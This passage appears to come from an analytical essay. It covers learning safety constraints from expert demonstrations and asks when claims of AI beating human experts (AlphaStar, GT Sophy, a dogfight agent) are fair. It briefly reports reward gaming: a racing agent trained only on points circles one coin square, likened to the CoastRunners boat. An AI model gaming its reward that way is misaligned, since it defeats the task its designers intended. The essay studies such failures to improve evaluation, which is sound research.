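Without a rule, the probability of five independent choices of the worse path is 0.12⁵, or about 0.00002. If a rule forbids the shortcut, only the worse path is left, so the probability is 1. The five choices are therefore about 40,000 times as likely with a rule as without one.

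This probability depends on how closely people pursue the reward. If the paths were worth 5 and 4, the probability of five avoidances would be about 0.001. It also depends on whether the choices are independent, which is doubtful for experts who learned from the same teachers. If all five copied one person's choice, the probability would be 12%.

When there are many possible constraints, Scobee and Sastry choose the one that makes the demonstrations most likely. This constraint removes the paths with the greatest total probability without removing any path that a demonstrator took. Applied without limit, this criterion would forbid everything that no demonstrator did, so their program adds one small constraint at a time, such as a single grid square, and stops when the next one would barely improve the match between predicted and observed behaviour.

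In one test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on a floor that the program divided into one-foot squares. The program had already learned a reward function from walks across the empty floor. It correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle, but it missed some of the obstacle's squares and wrongly added three others. A rule can be inferred from behaviour only if it changes what people would otherwise do. In a simulated grid, the program failed to learn a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because nobody heading for the goal would have made that move anyway.

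The method also requires demonstrations with no violations. In the 2020 dogfights, Banger's aircraft routinely came within 500 feet of Falco's. If the demonstrations included even one such pass, the program could not learn the 500-foot rule.

Anwar and colleagues extended the method to robots whose positions and movements vary continuously. A neural network estimates whether each action is allowed in each situation. Training alternates between two steps. First, an agent learns to maximize its reward within the limits set by the current estimates. Then the program lowers the estimates for actions the agent takes but the experts don't, and raises them for actions the experts take. An extra term in the objective discourages unnecessary prohibitions.

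One test used a small racetrack on which an agent earned 3 points whenever it drove onto a coin square. An agent trained only on the points drove back and forth over one coin square, like the boat in CoastRunners. An agent trained with a constraint learned from an expert that drove round the track drove round it too. In another test, a constraint learned from a simulated four-legged robot also worked for a version with two disabled legs. Two simpler methods produced constraints so broad that the new robots broke no rules but did worse at their tasks than robots trained without a constraint.

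### Constraints that forbid too much

In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) warn that programs that learn safety rules from demonstrations often forbid everything the expert did not do. To avoid this, they use demonstrations of several tasks that share the same safety rules. For example, someone making toast may never touch the sink, and someone washing up may never touch the toaster, but neither breaks a plate. Training the program on more tasks reduces the number of harmless actions it forbids.

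Kim and colleagues' proof that a constraint can be identified exactly requires as many distinct expert policies as there are combinations of situation and action, which is 648 for a nine-by-nine grid with eight possible moves. They therefore aim only for a policy that gets at least as much reward as the expert and is nearly as safe, and they prove that their basic method can find one with enough training.

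Even a program that learned perfectly from safe demonstrations would learn something different from the experts' own rule. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proves that the program learns where the demonstrator can no longer avoid failure. A good driver avoids a tree and also every position from which the car could no longer miss it. The program cannot distinguish the two, so it forbids both. The size of the forbidden region therefore depends on how well the vehicle can turn and stop. In simulations with about 200 pairs of starting points and goals, a sluggish car produced a larger region than an agile one.

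This matters when a machine learns from people. In the earlier head-on example, an aircraft that needed half a second to roll had to start turning at about 3,600 feet to stay 500 feet from its opponent. A pilot who needed another second to react would have to start at about 5,100 feet. A program that learned from such pilots would forbid waiting past about 5,100 feet, even for a machine that could safely wait until 3,600. Qadri and colleagues suggest learning a separate constraint from each of several vehicles and keeping only what all of them forbid.

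The larger region is an advantage for a run-time filter on the same aircraft, because it already allows for the time the aircraft needs to turn. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses the technique to build such filters.

### Inventing the forbidden alternatives

Many of these methods let an agent break the rule during training, or learn from records of agents that may have broken it. The method in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) needs only safe demonstrations. The program first uses them to learn how the robot moves. It then takes short stretches of expert behaviour, changes the actions at random, and predicts what would have happened. If it predicts that an altered version would have earned more reward than the expert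 did, it treats that version as forbidden.

The proof that this works assumes that the expert earns as much as the rules allow. The altered version earns more, so it must break a rule, because otherwise the expert could have used it.

In simulation, the method outperformed ICSDICE, an earlier method that also used possibly unsafe data. In four mazes, the overlap between the learned and true forbidden areas averaged 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.43 for ICSDICE. On five simulated robots, policies trained with the new method's constraints broke the hidden rules 35% to 97% less often than those trained with ICSDICE's. The largest reduction was from 87.5 to 2.8 violations per 1,000 time steps. However, the method requires a known reward function, and its predictions may be wrong for behaviour far from the demonstrations.

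Zhang and colleagues assume that experts are optimal, although they don't expect this to be perfectly true of real experts. The assumption is crucial for the question of forbidden tactics because it makes any better tactic that experts have missed count as a violation. Before 2017, a program that learned this way from professional Go players would probably have forbidden the early 3-3 invasion.

### Why avoidance is ambiguous

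Experts can rule out a tactic for different reasons and still behave the same way, and a lack of skill can also produce that behaviour. The table applies these reasons to the shortcut worth 10. It gives the probability that an expert takes the other path every time, and what should make the expert stop avoiding the shortcut.

| Reason for avoiding the shortcut | Five times | 100 times | What should end the avoidance |
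|---|---|---|---|
| No reason | 0.00002 | Almost 0 | Nothing to end |
| Expert thinks it is worth only 4 | 0.91 | 0.16 | Evidence that it works |
| Expert thinks its danger costs 6 | 0.91 | 0.16 | Removing the danger |
| A rule or custom forbids it | 1 | 1 | Suspending the rule |
| Expert cannot do it | 1 | 1 | Practice or better equipment |

If experts avoid a tactic five times, that is strong evidence that they have some reason, but almost no evidence of which one. A hundred avoidances without exception favour an absolute bar over a strong reluctance by about six to one. No number of avoidances can show whether experts avoid the tactic because it is weak or because it is dangerous, or whether they are following a rule or are unable to use the tactic, since both explanations in each pair predict exactly the same choices.

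Theorists have found the same problem in learning rewards from behaviour. If two reward functions lead to the same behaviour, "no estimator" can tell them apart from behaviour alone, according to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026). *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues that when people may be irrational, preferring the simplest explanation of their behaviour isn't enough to infer their preferences.

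The ambiguity matters because each reason calls for a different response. An agent should obey a rule that is part of its task, but it may test a tactic that experts think is weak. If experts avoid a tactic because they lack the skill for it, the agent may still be able to use it. A learner that avoids everything experts avoid also copies their mistakes. In the 1984 backgammon survey, all sixteen experts avoided the split with a 5-2, which later turned out to be slightly better. Under Scobee and Sastry's formula, if nothing prohibited the split, each expert had at most an even chance of avoiding it, so the chance that all sixteen would do so was at most 1 in 65,000. A program using the formula would therefore have inferred, with great confidence, that the split was prohibited, when the experts had only made the same mistake.

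A person's inability to choose an option can mislead a learner even more. In an example from *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), a shopper picks an expensive pack of peanuts because he cannot see a cheaper one with more peanuts in it. A robot that assumes he saw both would misread what he wants. In the worst case, a learner that is wrong about which options were available moves towards the opposite of the person's real preferences. Scobee and Sastry's definition of a constraint does not separate rules from physical limits, so it covers both a speed limit and the limits of a car's engine.

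Experts can also care about something without showing it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person teaching a robot to carry coffee across a table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and passes a laptop at varying distances. The robot cannot tell whether the distance doesn't matter or the person was too busy to control it.

### Evidence that could separate the reasons

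The simplest remedy is to ask people for more information. Merker and colleagues' robot identifies features that vary widely between demonstrations, names the ones it is uncertain about, and requests new demonstrations that account for them. In simulation, this method recovered people's preferences better than random questions. In tests with a real robot arm, people gave more informative demonstrations when the robot named the feature.

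Experts can also explain why they avoid a tactic. Price, the Navy squadron commander, objected to the head-on shot because it was risky and because it was unlikely to hit, and no record of his flying could have shown these to be separate reasons. However, a stated reason may be a bad one, like Phillip Martyn's warning that the 5-2 split was too dangerous.

Records of near misses can help check claims about danger. In the earlier example, testers needed about 60,000 passes without a collision to support a rate below one in 20,000. If one near miss in 100 ends in a collision, that limit corresponds to one near miss in 200 passes, and 600 passes without a near miss would be enough to support it. But the testers would need good evidence for the one-in-100 ratio. Existing records also cover only tactics that people sometimes try, so they may contain no near misses from a tactic that everyone avoids.

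Researchers can also change the stakes and see whether experts still avoid the tactic. If experts avoid it only because it is dangerous, they should start using it in a simulator. If they think it is weak, making the win more valuable should not lead them to use it. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) uses a similar approach, in which a learner creates different environments for an agent and learns its rewards by observing it.

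The 2020 dogfights happened to remove both the danger and the training rules, yet Price counted no valid shots by Banger. A literal reading of the table would suggest that Banger thought the head-on attack was weak or could not do it. Banger himself attributed this to habit, which can persist after the reason for it is gone. A fair test would have to give people time to practise under the new conditions.

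Using experts of different ability may also help. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, combine demonstrations from several imperfect people to narrow down the rewards that could explain them all. But someone has to state how far each person falls short of the best possible behaviour, and nobody knows that when the dispute is whether the experts are making a mistake.

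### Learning from verdicts

Judgements can cover behaviour that is missing from demonstrations, including tactics that only a machine has tried. For example, a race steward can judge a push that no good driver would attempt. Judgements can also separate fairness from effectiveness, since a steward can penalise a push that worked.

Getting enough labelled examples is difficult. Sony AI gave up on a classifier for blame because it had too few labelled collisions. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) shows that a program can learn people's goals even from very poor demonstrations, provided it has trained on examples with known goals. But new cases have to resemble the training examples, and an agent that searches for unpunished pushes will tend to find cases that don't.

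Comparisons are often easier to collect than scores, because a judge only has to say which of two performances was better. The Bradley–Terry model turns these answers into a ranking. It gives each agent i a score bᵢ and assumes that a judge prefers agent i to agent j with probability

exp(bᵢ) / (exp(bᵢ) + exp(bⱼ)).

This is Scobee and Sastry's formula for a choice between two paths, with scores in place of rewards. The program picks the scores that best fit the judges' answers.

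### Language models as reward writers and judges

Ma and colleagues used such comparisons to design rewards for Gran Turismo 7. They gave the language model GPT-4o one instruction, to win races while obeying standard motorsport rules and showing good sportsmanship. It received a list of the available data, such as the cars' positions, but no reward function to copy. In each round it described several reward terms in English, turned them into code and chose their weights. It did this ten times, producing ten reward functions.

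A filter then kept the five reward functions that agreed most with earlier comparisons. If a reward function ranks the preferred driving higher in P of n comparisons, its agreement score is (2P − n)/n, which runs from −1 to 1. The researchers trained an agent on each of the five, and GPT-4.1 compared every pair of agents using video and driving data. The researchers used the Bradley–Terry model to pick the winner from these comparisons. One researcher wrote comments on the winner's driving, and GPT-4o used them to improve the reward. After four rounds, the researchers trained the final agents for five times as long.

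The filter probably contributed little. It predicted later preferences comfortably better than chance only with about 100 comparisons, and each round added just ten.

Ma and colleagues tested each agent in four-lap races, starting it last against 19 of the game's built-in drivers. An agent that exceeded a limit on time off the course or time in contact with other cars counted as finishing last. Ma and colleagues set these limits at the highest values among five newly trained GT Sophy agents, so GT Sophy could never exceed them, and they acknowledge that this biased the comparison in its favour.

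They ran the full system ten times, along with two variants. One generated a single reward function per round, with no filter or comparisons, and the other replaced the researcher's comments with a language model's. The table also includes a human who regularly ranks in the top 5% of players. The last row gives the average distance to the leading car for the best agent of each kind, where smaller is better.

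| | Full system | One reward per round | No human comments | GT Sophy | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs within both limits | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 | Passes by definition | Not reported |
| Runs with better average placing than GT Sophy | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 | – | – |
| Best agent's distance to the leader, metres | 243 | 269 | 320 | 318 | 549 |

The system can produce very fast agents within these limits, but only three runs in ten beat GT Sophy, so picking the best of ten overstates its typical performance. All the races used one car on one track. GPT-4o evidently supplied some unwritten norms itself, since all 200 reward functions it wrote for the full system discouraged collisions. But without human comments, most runs still exceeded the limits. Identifying a norm is easier than giving it the right weight. Newer language models might need less help.

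The limits are also a rough measure of sportsmanship. A car that gets hit uses up its allowance as fast as the car that hit it, and a short, hard shove that gains a place may use less than a long, harmless scrape.

Ma and colleagues compared GPT-4.1's preferences with those of ten people who knew the game. It agreed with them 74% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with one another (79%). When it had only video, its agreement fell to 63%; guessing would give 50%. But the judges chose the better agent overall, so they could prefer a fast, rough driver to a slower, fair one without approving of the roughness. To learn the rule, a program would need separate answers about whether each move worked, was safe and was fair.

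## What would make the comparison with human experts fair?

Saying that an agent beats human experts can mean that it wins under the contest's rules, under the rules professionals must follow, with information and speed like a person's, or without taking more risk than a person would. Each of these claims needs its own evidence. The table applies them to Falco's 5–0 win over Banger in 2020.

| Claim | What the two sides must share | Evidence from 2020 |
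|---|---|---|
| It wins under the contest's rules | Rules and scoring | Five wins in five fights |
| It wins under the rules people work by | The training rules on distance and angle | None, because the contest did not enforce them |
| It wins with comparable information and speed | A similar view of the opponent, similar reactions and aim | Weak, because Banger had matching data but had to read it and aim by hand |
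| It wins at comparable risk | A simulator with collisions, and similar accident rates | None, because the simulator left collisions out |

An agent can meet one of these standards and miss another. GT Sophy, for example, won its second match under the stewards' rules but reacted faster than its opponents. People who read only that an AI beat a fighter pilot may well assume all four claims are true.

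### AlphaStar's first ten wins

The best-documented argument about information and speed concerns StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build bases and armies and fight in real time. In December 2018, Google DeepMind's program AlphaStar played five games against each of two professionals, Dario Wünsch (known as TLO) and Grzegorz Komincz (MaNa). It won all ten, although TLO was not playing the faction he uses professionally.

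Speed matters in StarCraft because a fast player can direct each soldier separately. The usual measure is actions per minute. DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), gives averages of 277 for the program, 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. The program took an average of 350 milliseconds to react to what it observed. DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had won by making better decisions, not by clicking faster.

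These averages were misleading. Five days later DeepMind added a note explaining that rapid-fire keys had inflated TLO's figure and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's. *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) reports that in one game, MaNa's fastest five seconds, at 615 actions per minute, came early on, when he was switching between groups of units without giving them new orders. AlphaStar's fastest five seconds, at 495, came in battle, when most of its actions needed precise timing.

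Korzekwa then examined 15 matches between human professionals. The players usually peaked at 200 to 350 actions per minute in battle, and he found nobody who clearly exceeded 450. AlphaStar averaged over 400 for five seconds on 14 occasions and over 500 on six. Korzekwa is not an expert player and judged for himself which moments counted as battle, but the gap is large.

Falco's modest-sounding rate of ten decisions a second could mislead in the same way, because Falco won through its aim during a few seconds of each head-on pass. To compare speed fairly, we have to look at the moments that decide the contest.

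AlphaStar could also see the whole map at once, apart from areas that the game hides from both players. A person sees one screen at a time and has to move a camera to see more. In January 2019 MaNa beat a version of AlphaStar that had to use a camera. His win doesn't show how much the wider view had helped, because the new version had trained for seven days, half as long as the agents that beat him, and he exploited an obvious flaw in how it managed its units. In DeepMind's internal ratings, the camera version was almost as strong as one with the full view.

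### The limits DeepMind added

DeepMind then agreed on stricter conditions with professional players and Blizzard, the game's publisher. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes them. AlphaStar had to use a camera and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds, not counting duplicates. It needed about 110 milliseconds to process an observation. It also decided in advance when to look next, on average 370 milliseconds later, so it could be late to notice a surprise.

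The cap of 22 actions looks strict, since it works out at 264 a minute. But a second post, also titled DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), explains that one agent action can count as up to three on the game's own counter, because it can select a unit, an ability and a target together. In a burst, the cap therefore allows up to

22 × 3 × 12 = 792

game actions per minute, which is more than the bursts Korzekwa had criticised. AlphaStar seldom got near this. Korzekwa found no burst above 380 in the replays he checked of games that players believed they had played against it, though Vinyals and colleagues recorded some rare higher peaks.

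AlphaStar then played anonymously on Blizzard's public server. Its opponents had agreed that they might meet it, but they did not know when. The final version won 61 of 90 games and ranked above 99.8% of ranked players. Its best rating with any faction was 6,275, while TLO's average was 6,336. In Blizzard's rating model, a player rated r beats one rated s with a probability of about

Φ((r − s) / 568),

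where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives AlphaStar a 46% chance against TLO, whom an earlier version had beaten 5–0. The limits may explain part of the drop, but other conditions changed too. The new version had to handle three factions and four maps instead of one of each, and TLO presumably earned his rating with his usual faction.

Some players still objected. According to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*, people who watched replays of a half-trained version saw actions that would be extremely difficult or impossible for a person. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledged that AlphaStar could select units anywhere on the map more flexibly than people can, but thought it made little use of this. Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI* pointed out that human action counts include wasted clicks, so equal counts still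 favour the machine. TLO wrote that the game now felt "very fair". His opinion was informed but not independent, since he had helped to set the limits and was an author of the study.

In a comment on the LessWrong copy of *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, a reader raised the more basic objection that people can already click fast enough to control individual units but cannot work out what to do quickly enough. A cap on actions does not remove AlphaStar's advantage in making decisions quickly.

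It is unclear whether this advantage is unfair, since people admire quick thinking in a human champion. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) lists seven ways a contest between a person and a machine can be unequal: information, available actions, experience, access to recorded knowledge, computing power, emotions and fatigue, and common sense. Contests between people usually try to equalise only information and actions, and treat the rest as part of a player's skill. Canaan and colleagues conclude that a completely fair machine opponent would have to be essentially a human with a human past. Researchers can still say which inequalities remain and test whether any of them explains the result.

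### Slower reactions and a camera in Gran Turismo

Sony AI did such a test for GT Sophy's reaction time. The agent responded in 23 to 30 milliseconds, compared with the 200 to 250 milliseconds often quoted for professional athletes. Wurman and colleagues retrained it with added delays of 100, 200 and 250 milliseconds, and each version still drove faster laps than any human. They used Lago Maggiore, the track where the best human drivers came closest to GT Sophy, so even a small loss of speed could have changed the result.

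However, the agent drove these laps alone. On an empty track, a driver with an exact map can plan nearly everything in advance. Racing tests reactions much more, because a rival may brake early or move across, but Wurman and colleagues report no races with the delay.

The researchers also tested how often the agent needed to act. GT Sophy acted ten times a second, while the wheels and pedals that competitive players use register 60 changes a second. Rates above ten brought no substantial gain, so the lower rate was hardly a handicap. GT Sophy had an advantage in seeing behind it, because it received the exact positions of the cars there, while people have to check their mirrors. But it represented each car as a single point and could detect kerbs only by driving on them. People could also change gear and adjust the traction control, which GT Sophy could not do.

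*A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (Lee, Seno and colleagues, 2025) describes a later agent that raced without most of the extra information. It received only a forward view of 64 by 64 pixels and measurements of its own car's speed, acceleration, rotation and steering. During a race it had no map and no data on other cars' positions, so it had to remember any car that left the picture. In training, however, a separate network that evaluated its choices did have the exact positions.

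The agent and two human players each started last against 19 of the game's built-in drivers, rather than racing against each other. The researchers measured how far each was ahead of or behind the best built-in driver after four laps. One player regularly ranked in the top 3% to 5% in online time trials, and the other was Mikail Hizal, a former world champion. The agent beat both players on two tracks. On the third, it beat most of the champion's results but spent more time in contact with other cars.

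The human players had unlimited practice. They could also restart a trial if they spun off, so their results leave out their worst mistakes. But each drove only three trials per track, too few to show how much a champion's results vary. The researchers picked the best saved version of the agent from each of three training runs, and each selected agent drove 500 races. During training, the game paused until the agent's commands arrived, so the agent did not have to learn to cope with a delay, which makes the comparison much less fair on speed than on information.

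### Practice under different rules

Removing a rule for both sides does not make them equal if only one side has trained under it for years. In 2020 neither side had to follow the training rules, but Banger, unlike Falco, had habits from years of flying under them.

Sometimes a rule applies only to human players. OpenAI's agents for Dota 2, a team battle game, could specify an ability, a target and a delay in a single command. Canaan and colleagues cite a Motherboard article that called such advantages "basically cheating", because tournaments had disqualified people for using programmable mice.

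Banger, however, could adapt between fights, unlike Falco. This can be a strong advantage. The champion Valerio Gallo lost a time trial at Lago Maggiore to GT Sophy, with a lap of 114.466 seconds against 114.249. After seeing the agent's path around the track, he improved to 114.181, beating the agent's time.

OpenAI's Dota agents won 99.4% of their competitive games during four days of public play, yet one human team beat them ten times in a row. If every team had the same 0.6% chance in each game, the probability of ten straight wins would be

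0.006¹⁰ ≈ 6 × 10⁻²³.

That team was evidently much better against the agents than the average suggests, and it may have found a weakness it could exploit repeatedly. Vinyals and colleagues say that AlphaStar's anonymous games did not directly measure this kind of weakness, because opponents could not study AlphaStar from one game to the next.

Banger adapted for his last fight, but ten minutes of fighting was little time to replace habits built up over years. His freedom to adapt probably made up for only a small part of the difference in the amount of practice.

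Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, distinguishes performance, which is what a person or machine does in a test, from competence, which is what they are capable of. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* explains that the two can differ because of how researchers give the test to each side. Banger's performance, in which he took no valid shots, does not show how well a pilot could use the head-on attack after practising it.

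The opposite mistake is to compare a machine with an imaginary person who makes no errors. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls this bias "anthropofabulation". Dismissing Falco's win on the grounds that a properly prepared pilot would have beaten it would be an example, since nobody has tested such a pilot.

### What five wins can show

If the fights were independent and Falco won each with probability p, it would win all five with probability p⁵. A 95% interval for p leaves out the values that would make such a result very unlikely, by convention below 2.5%. The lower limit is therefore the p for which

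p⁵ = 0.025,

which is about 0.48. The interval runs from 48% to 100%, so a 5–0 score does not quite rule out an evenly matched pair. Ten straight wins would raise the lower limit to 69%, and it would take about 35 to raise it to 90%. AlphaStar's 61 wins in 90 games give an interval of roughly 57% to 77%. That is a less impressive record than 5–0, but it gives a much more precise estimate.

The five fights were not independent, because the same pilot brought the same habits to each one. A common rough correction replaces the number of fights n with

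n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between fights by the same pilot. If ρ were 0.2, five fights would count as about 2.8, and the lower limit would fall to about 27%. Banger's change of tactics is a further problem. If his chances differed from one fight to the next, Falco had no single true win rate to estimate.

The interval also applies only to Banger. As evidence of what share of F-16 pilots would lose a match to Falco, the result is a sample of one. Even if Banger were a random choice, the same calculation with one trial would give a lower limit of 2.5% for that share. Testing more pilots would therefore be far more informative than having Banger fly more fights.

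Newer standards for reporting human results would make such limits easier to see. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reports on AI models' abilities in chemistry and biology, reports should state how many people took part, what their qualifications were, how the testers recruited them, what resources they had and how their test differed from the model's. Many reports leave out much of this. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited reports on 101 tests for models that interpret images. Of the 49 that gave a human baseline, only one stated a time limit for the people.

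### When a handicap makes sense

One objection to slowing a machine down is that it hides what the machine can do. An air force choosing an uncrewed aircraft has no reason to care whether its reactions are fair to human pilots. Canaan and colleagues accept that some abilities that seem unfair in a game, such as acting very often or handling huge amounts of information, could be extremely desirable in practical work. They also cite an argument that it was right for AlphaStar to use its advantages, because DeepMind's aim was to develop methods for real problems.

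Whether to handicap the agent depends on the claim being tested. A test of whether Falco could shoot down a crewed aircraft should not slow its reactions, but should give it realistic sensors. A test of whether human pilots are wrong to avoid the head-on shot needs an agent that reacts and aims more like a person, because the shot may be worth taking only with superhuman aim.

A rough calculation shows why reaction time could matter. Suppose an attacker and its target are 2,000 feet apart and closing at 1,520 feet per second when the target begins a 9 g turn. If the attacker holds its course, the target leaves the narrow cone of the 2020 contest's gun after about 0.4 seconds. An attacker that reacts in 0.1 seconds has 0.3 seconds left to correct its aim, while one that needs 0.25 seconds has 0.15.

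Developers could therefore retrain Falco with a quarter-second delay, as Sony AI did with GT Sophy, and make its aim less precise. If it still attacked head-on and won, the doctrine for human pilots would be in doubt. If it went back to maneuvering behind opponents, pilots would have been right about what they can do, even if attacking head-on works well for a machine.

A handicap does not always make an agent weaker. In a simplified version of AlphaStar's training, Vinyals and colleagues found that both tightening and loosening the cap on how fast the agent could act reduced its performance. They suggested that agents with a looser cap may have learned finer control of individual units instead of a variety of strategies.

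### A protocol for dogfights

A better test of the head-on attack would compare two agents and two groups of pilots in a simulator that includes collisions and debris. Both agents would use the same learning method and train for the same time, but only one would follow the Air Force's limits on distance and angle. That agent should still train against some opponents that break the limits, or it would be as unprepared for a head-on attack as Banger was.

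The organisers would randomly assign pilots to practise either under the training rules or without them. Both groups would get the same number of simulator hours, so the organisers could separate the benefit of getting used to the headset and controls from the effect of practising without the rules.

| Rules during the fight | Agent trained | Pilots practised | What the result would show |
|---|---|---|---|
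| Off | Without the rules | Under the rules | Whether the 2020 result holds for more pilots |
| Off | Without the rules | Without the rules | How much the agent's advantage depends on pilots' lack of practice |
| Off | Under the rules | Without the rules | How much the forbidden tactics add |
| On | Under the rules | Under the rules | Whether the agent wins under the rules pilots work by |

Suppose the agents won 95%, 75%, 65% and 60% of these fights, in the order of the table. Pilots' lack of practice would account for 20 percentage points of the agent's win rate, and the forbidden tactics would add 10 points against prepared pilots. The agent would still have a smaller advantage under the training rules. If the agent trained under the rules also won 75% against prepared pilots, the head-on attack would have added nothing, and the agent's aim and flying would be more likely explanations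 for its wins.

With 20 pilots in each group and ten fights per pilot in each row, every row would have 200 fights. If ρ is again 0.2, these are equivalent to about 71 independent fights. The 20-point difference would have a margin of error of about 11 points, so the test could detect it. The 10-point difference would have a margin of about 15, and reducing that to 10 would take more than twice as many pilots. The margin might be smaller because the same pilots would face both agents.

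The organisers should spread the fights over several days. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* notes that people, unlike algorithms, tire over many trials. Pilots should meet the agents in random order without knowing which one they are fighting, as in AlphaStar's matches on a public server. Comparing early fights with late ones would show how much the pilots adapt. Afterwards, some pilots should study recordings of one agent and fight it as often as they like, to find out whether it has a weakness they can exploit repeatedly.

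For every fight, the organisers should report the winner, the closest distance between the aircraft, any gun attacks that continued past the angle limit, and any collision. They should record these for both sides, since Banger's aircraft broke the limits too. A single score would hide how many violations each win involved, and a pass mark like the one in the Gran Turismo reward experiments would hide differences between agents that pass. Lee and colleagues avoided both problems by plotting each driver's winning margin against the time spent in contact with other cars.

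These records would also allow a comparison at equal risk. In the earlier invented example, holding collisions to 0.5% of fights cut the agent's win rate from 80% to about 64%. If pilots also collided in 0.5% of fights, the fair comparison would be between their win rate and the agent's 64%.

Measuring collision rates this low would be difficult. Even if 200 fights in a row ended without a collision, the testers could say with 95% confidence only that the rate was below about 1.5%. They would have to count near misses or run thousands of extra fights against programs that imitate the pilots.

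If flying under the training rules builds habits, practising without them under this protocol may also build habits, which pilots could take back to real aircraft. The organisers could reduce this risk by recruiting retired pilots, or by keeping active pilots out of practice dogfights until they had retrained under the rules.
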